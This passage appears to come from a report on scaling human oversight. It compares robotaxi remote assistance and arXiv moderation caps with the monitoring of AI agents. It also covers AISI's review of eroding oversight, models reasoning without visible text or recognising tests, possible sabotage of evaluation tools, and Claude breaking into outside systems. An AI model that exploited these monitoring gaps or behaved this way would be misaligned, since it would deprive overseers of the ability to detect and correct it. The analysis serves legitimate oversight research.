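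The jobs also differ, because the Chinese officers must be able to take control of a vehicle and handle emergencies, while Waymo's staff only give advice. A Chinese officer can give each vehicle up to 20 minutes of attention per hour of operation, compared with about 1.4 minutes at Waymo. Under the Chinese rule, the number of officers has to grow as fast as the fleet, however reliable the cars become.

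### Why the ratio can rise

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The replies describe similar arrangements. A vehicle sends a request when it encounters something unusual, a person offers information or suggests a path, and the vehicle's software decides whether to follow the suggestion.

The vehicles can also cope when nobody answers them. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora driverless truck that gets no answer makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. A company can therefore staff for a normal busy period rather than the worst one imaginable, because a staff shortage should cause delays rather than crashes.

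Since the vehicles start the requests, nobody has to watch the ones that are running normally. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, an exchange typically lasts only seconds, and the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person answers. In the fan-out formula, unattended running times are therefore long and attention times very short, which is why one person can cover so many vehicles.

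Waymo also reports that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved. If mileage tripled and requests per mile fell by two-thirds, the same 70 people could handle the work. Waymo hasn't published the rate of decline, so we can't tell whether it is close to that.

Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6% by early 2026. If the number of other requests per mile had stayed the same, total requests per mile would have fallen by 89%. But these figures are shares, not rates per mile, so the total could have fallen by much less if other requests became more common.

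In their replies, Tesla and Zoox describe arrangements that differ from Waymo's. Tesla says its staff can, as a last resort, drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more staff, transfers work to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis available to customers. The last measure is an example of an oversight bottleneck, since Zoox offers fewer rides when it runs short of human attention.

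### Help on request and independent checking

In remote assistance, the vehicle decides when to involve a person, so the person sees only the situations the vehicle has recognized as difficult. An independent checker would choose which situations to examine, including ones where the vehicle was confident.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet makes 1,000 dangerous decisions in a year, and the cars request remote help only with the 900 that their software flags as uncertain. A perfect remote staff could prevent at most those 900. Tripling the staff would shorten the wait for help but wouldn't prevent the other 100, because staff would receive no requests about them.

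Waymo's car also evaluates a remote assistant's advice and can reject it, which is the reverse of oversight. This protects passengers from careless staff but gives the staff little power to correct the car. The protection is incomplete. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

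The companies also check their vehicles in other ways. Waymo tests every software release, which covers the whole fleet at once, like an audit of an AI model. It also reports that its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. That comparison is much better evidence of safety than any staffing ratio. Waymo can make it because serious crashes are hard to overlook and human drivers provide a baseline.

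All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo and May Mobility also withheld their internal policies and details of any crashes or near-misses to which remote assistance contributed, calling them confidential business information. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is working on legislation.

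The missing request frequency matters because the same staffing figures could fit a service that depends heavily on people or one that rarely needs them. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer and staff are busy 70% of the time, Waymo's 70 people could answer almost a million requests a week, or one for every four miles driven. They could also be answering a small fraction of that number and spending most of their time waiting.

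As with agents, a rising ratio of vehicles to staff could mean that the vehicles perform better or that they refer fewer decisions to people. To tell which, outsiders would need the rate of requests for human help and the rate of crashes and traffic violations for the same period.

### When many vehicles need help at once

A high ratio of vehicles to supervisors works only if the vehicles need help at different times. On the evening of March 31, 2026, 80 to 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on main roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan after losing contact with the company's cloud platform, according to 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Stopping in place was the cars' procedure for minimizing risk. Other drivers ran into some of them, and the emergency buttons and phones in the cars failed to bring effective help. Some passengers waited nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic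 police freed them. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number of cars at 100 or more and notes that police reported no injuries.

More remote staff would not have solved the main problem, because they couldn't have guided cars that had lost their connection. But a shared fault could overwhelm the staff even while the connection still worked. If all 1,600 moving cars in the Waymo example stopped at the same time and each needed five minutes of help, 70 people would take almost two hours to reach the last one.

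Chinese authorities suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months and then resumed them (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft national standard completed in June requires the cars to cope on their own when remote assistance fails. The government released the final standard in August, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027 (People's Daily, 2026, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*). The draft would make vehicles less dependent on remote staff, whereas the 2023 guidelines require more staff per vehicle.

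### Rationing submissions to arXiv

At arXiv, volunteer moderators see every submission, whether or not the author thinks it needs attention. They check that a paper is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards. They don't verify its results, so this is independent checking to a fairly low standard.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by an average of about 10% a year in the first eight years and 40% a year in the last two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

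AI is probably the main cause of this growth, though not the only possible one. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years. According to Gault (2026), moderators also report more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more dense papers written by AI. A fairly small group of authors submits many of the low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so careful authors can wait days or weeks for their papers to appear.

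Since October 1, 2026, each person may submit only two papers a month to arXiv. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, the effort of writing a paper limited how many anyone could submit, and moderators only had to restrain a few extreme cases. The new rule replaces that natural limit. A rejected paper still counts toward the two because it has used a moderator's time (闻乐, 2026). This gives authors a reason to check a paper before they submit it.

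In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had been growing by just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the policy by, and the increase might have been larger without the cap.

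The cap may have little effect on the total, partly because it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit. The cap also doesn't limit how many people submit. If the number of people sending two papers each grows from 20,000 to 50,000, arXiv receives 100,000 papers instead of 40,000. A cap on the total, as Naito proposes, would protect reviewers more reliably but would make authors wait or turn them away.

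Before the cap, arXiv had tried to reduce the load in other ways. It stopped accepting most computer science survey articles and opinion pieces unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere, which shifted the checking to journals and conferences. In January 2026, it began requiring an established author to endorse each new author. In May, it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). Collecting that evidence also takes work, and experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule at scale.

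Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record each month depend on how much time volunteers have, even though people using AI can now do good research much faster. The cap does treat a productive laboratory and a careless author alike, because it limits quantity when reviewers have no quick way to recognize quality. The laboratory has to hold back a sound third paper each month, while the careless author can still submit two worthless ones.

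### Which AI agents resemble each case

An agent resembles a robotaxi when it works alone and asks a person for help or a decision when it needs one, as Claude did before deploying its repair to Anthropic's data pipeline. One person might cover even more of these agents than a Waymo staff member covers cars, because an agent that stops in the middle of a spreadsheet doesn't block traffic as a stopped car can.

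The comparison is less reassuring about mistakes that an agent doesn't notice. A wrong number in a report doesn't cause a crash, and someone may rely on it for months. A misaligned agent would also have no reason to ask for help with something it was trying to hide. OpenAI's monitoring is a closer match for independent checking because its monitors read agents' work whether or not the agents ask for help.

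The arXiv case resembles a company in which many employees run agents but share a few reviewers, such as the developer at Trellis who reviews most changes to the user interface. An employee who starts more agents benefits from the extra output, while the reviewers do most of the extra work. A monthly quota on submissions that also counts rejected work would give employees a reason to check the work before submitting it. The quota would have to apply to a person or a team, since anyone could get around a per-agent limit by starting another copy. The company could also cap total submissions, because it controls all the agents.

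Such a quota works only if nobody can bypass the review. A researcher who has used up the month's two submissions can post a third paper on another website. Employees under pressure to deliver may likewise release work without review unless their company's systems prevent it.

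## What outside evaluators and interviewed experts report

Quotas like arXiv's limit how much work reaches reviewers, but neither quotas nor monitoring more of the work changes how much a reviewer learns from each piece. OpenAI monitors nearly all of its internal coding traffic, yet a monitor can catch only misbehavior that leaves some sign. Most of the evidence on what monitors catch comes from the developers that run them, but government researchers and independent evaluators have started to examine it.

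### What oversight depends on today

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight*, a broad review by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. It draws on published research, their own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities. The review covers five sources of information about a model.

| Source | What overseers can learn from it now | How it could become less useful |
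|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Whether the model does anything obviously harmful, in tests or in use | Models recognize tests and behave differently in them |
| Written reasoning | The plans behind a model's actions | Models reason without writing it down |
| Internal activity | Warning signs that the model doesn't mention | People can no longer interpret the model's internal concepts |
| Memory | What the model has stored or passed on to other systems, in readable text | Models store memories as numbers or keep learning after release |
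| Honesty training | What the model admits to having done wrong | Honesty learned in training doesn't carry over to real use |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene, but they don't claim that oversight is already failing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes existing methods as largely effective on today's systems. But these methods work because of features that models happen to have, such as reasoning in text, and developers could accidentally lose those features.

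The review identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. None is certain, so the conclusion depends on all of them together. If there were 20 independent ways, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 88%. The ways the review identifies aren't independent, and some would do little damage. In Taylor's (2026) summary of *Loss of Oversight*, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches its stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. These percentages are the team's judgments, not measurements.

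Changes to memory could make audits much more expensive. If each copy of a model kept updating its own weights after release, the copies would diverge, and auditors would have to examine them separately or keep repeating the audit.

The experts disagreed on several points, including whether new designs will let models do all their reasoning internally, which would remove one of the best sources of information. They also disagreed on whether it is enough to watch a model's actions and block or reverse the suspicious ones. If it is, losing the written reasoning would matter much less.

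Interviews are a good way to learn which problems specialists take seriously, and some of these specialists know unpublished things about unreleased systems. But 25 interviews can't measure how often a model misbehaves or how much a monitor misses. The experts also read the same papers and talk to one another. If their errors were as correlated as those of the AI judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues, 25 experts would provide only about as much evidence as four independent ones.

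### Reasoning that models don't write down

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is currently the most informative of the five sources. A model working on a hard problem writes out intermediate steps, much as a person uses paper for long division. When the model needs those steps to reach the answer, it can't easily leave them out, and a monitor can read them.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this advantage might be fragile. Further training could make the text less like ordinary language, and rewarding answers that look good could change the reasoning behind them. Even if developers read the reasoning only to find and fix loopholes in training, many rounds of this might produce models whose reasoning reveals less.

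AISI has since tracked monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

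Models can now solve much harder problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best figure for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Difficult thinking therefore no longer has to leave a written record, but the result doesn't show that models are hiding misbehavior, since solving a math problem isn't the same as planning to deceive someone.

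In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. If that pattern holds, a developer that spends its revenue on better pretraining gets more capable agents, but each of them may also be harder to monitor.

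OpenAI's chief scientist gave a similar explanation in September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on monitoring its models' reasoning because pretraining has improved, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. This is difficult to keep up when reasoning is mixed with messages, because OpenAI has to supervise many of the messages.

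Losing visible reasoning increases the review load even if the amount of AI work stays the same. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of serious misbehavior when it can read an agent's reasoning, but only 50% from the actions alone. Adding a second monitor whose mistakes are independent would raise the 50% to 75%, and a third would raise it to 88%. Getting back to 80% would therefore take between two and three times as much monitoring per agent. If AI work tripled in the same year, monitoring capacity would have to grow six- to ninefold. If the actions contain no trace of the problem, all the monitors miss the same cases and more compute doesn't help. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cautions that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

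Outsiders could follow the decline more closely if developers published regular measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for the monitoring of reasoning to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. A company that published only its monitor's accuracy could therefore look better protected than it is.

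### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR's position on Anthropic was roughly that it had found nothing alarming but doubted that the company's methods would have revealed a problem. Anthropic had judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had worked.

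Outside evaluators called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities has to be revisited with every new model, and the limits are getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on trends in earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

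Anthropic acknowledges some of the same weaknesses. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognize tests more often than the company thinks. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the summer 2025 models "very low". The change from "very low" to "low" is consistent with growing risk, but it is weak evidence because neither term is quantified.

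The reviewers called their October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much deeper access for its next assessment but could tell the public less about what it found. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that the redactions mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence involved,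 but readers have to trust its interpretation, and METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

An audit of this kind can establish whether a developer's argument is coherent, whether the private evidence matches the public account, and whether the safeguards exist. It can also find specific failures, but it can't rule out a hidden aim that the available tests wouldn't reveal, even if auditors get more access to those tests.

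### Six people and 481 million transcripts

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can look at training, internal use and monitoring.

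Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

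In November, OpenAI named four organizations for a first phase of assessments: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. The team may also explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

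OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable.

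These teams are tiny compared with the work they oversee. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of what Anthropic's models had done, looking for cases in which Claude broke into outside systems. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, six people working full-time would need almost 13 years to read the flagged ones and about 670 years to read all 481 million.

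The comparison looks similar at OpenAI. If Apollo's six people tried to follow all the agents in the earlier example of a 1,000-researcher laboratory, they would have about 30 seconds for each day of an agent's work.

Embedded evaluators can do more good by testing a company's own search of its transcripts than by repeating it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed some, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Having to show its evidence to an outsider helped Anthropic find its own mistake, and that benefit doesn't depend on how many transcripts the outsider reads.

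Evaluators' workload grows with the number of new models, companies and safeguards. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and rising compute costs were already making it hard for evaluators to keep up in July. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies rely on some of the same scarce expertise.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses the social ties, and its blunt October review is some evidence that they don't stop it from criticizing Anthropic in public. The other two objections are harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors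 who work inside banks, but a bank can't revoke its supervisors' authority.

### Whether better AI will bring better oversight

The case for optimism is that advances in AI can produce better checkers as well as work that is harder to check. Pachocki points out that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually come with general progress in AI. For instance, monitoring a model's reasoning became possible only when developers built models that reason in text. He hopes to train monitors that read a model's internal activity as well as its words, and OpenAI plans to use an automated AI researcher to work on alignment. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the experts in *Loss of Oversight* thought that training models to support oversight could, with enough effort, become one of the main ways to maintain it.

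The experiments by Chen and colleagues support part of this, since AI agents beat experienced researchers at reducing known failures that had a clear measure of success. But Pachocki warns that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Much of oversight is hard to measure, so automated researchers may get better at almost everything else before they get better at oversight.

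Using AI for this work also makes oversight depend on the systems being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the tools used to evaluate those same models. A misaligned model could have sabotaged them. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review may well catch mistakes, but it isn't independent evidence about Claude.

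Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds Pachocki's argument circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. The argument can work if a company trains a model, uses it to improve monitoring, and trains the next one only when monitoring has caught up. If the company trains the next model before then, it will be using its improved monitors on a system they weren't designed for.

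Pachocki doesn't think safeguards are keeping up. He warns against scaling at full speed and expects general AI progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". He isn't an outsider, but he has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, and his company sells the systems whose scaling he wants to slow.

Low confidence slows AI work only if someone acts on it. OpenAI did so when it paused some training in July and September 2026, both times after an incident. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common and wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. For now, the embedded evaluators investigate and publish their findings, and the companies decide whether to continue the work.
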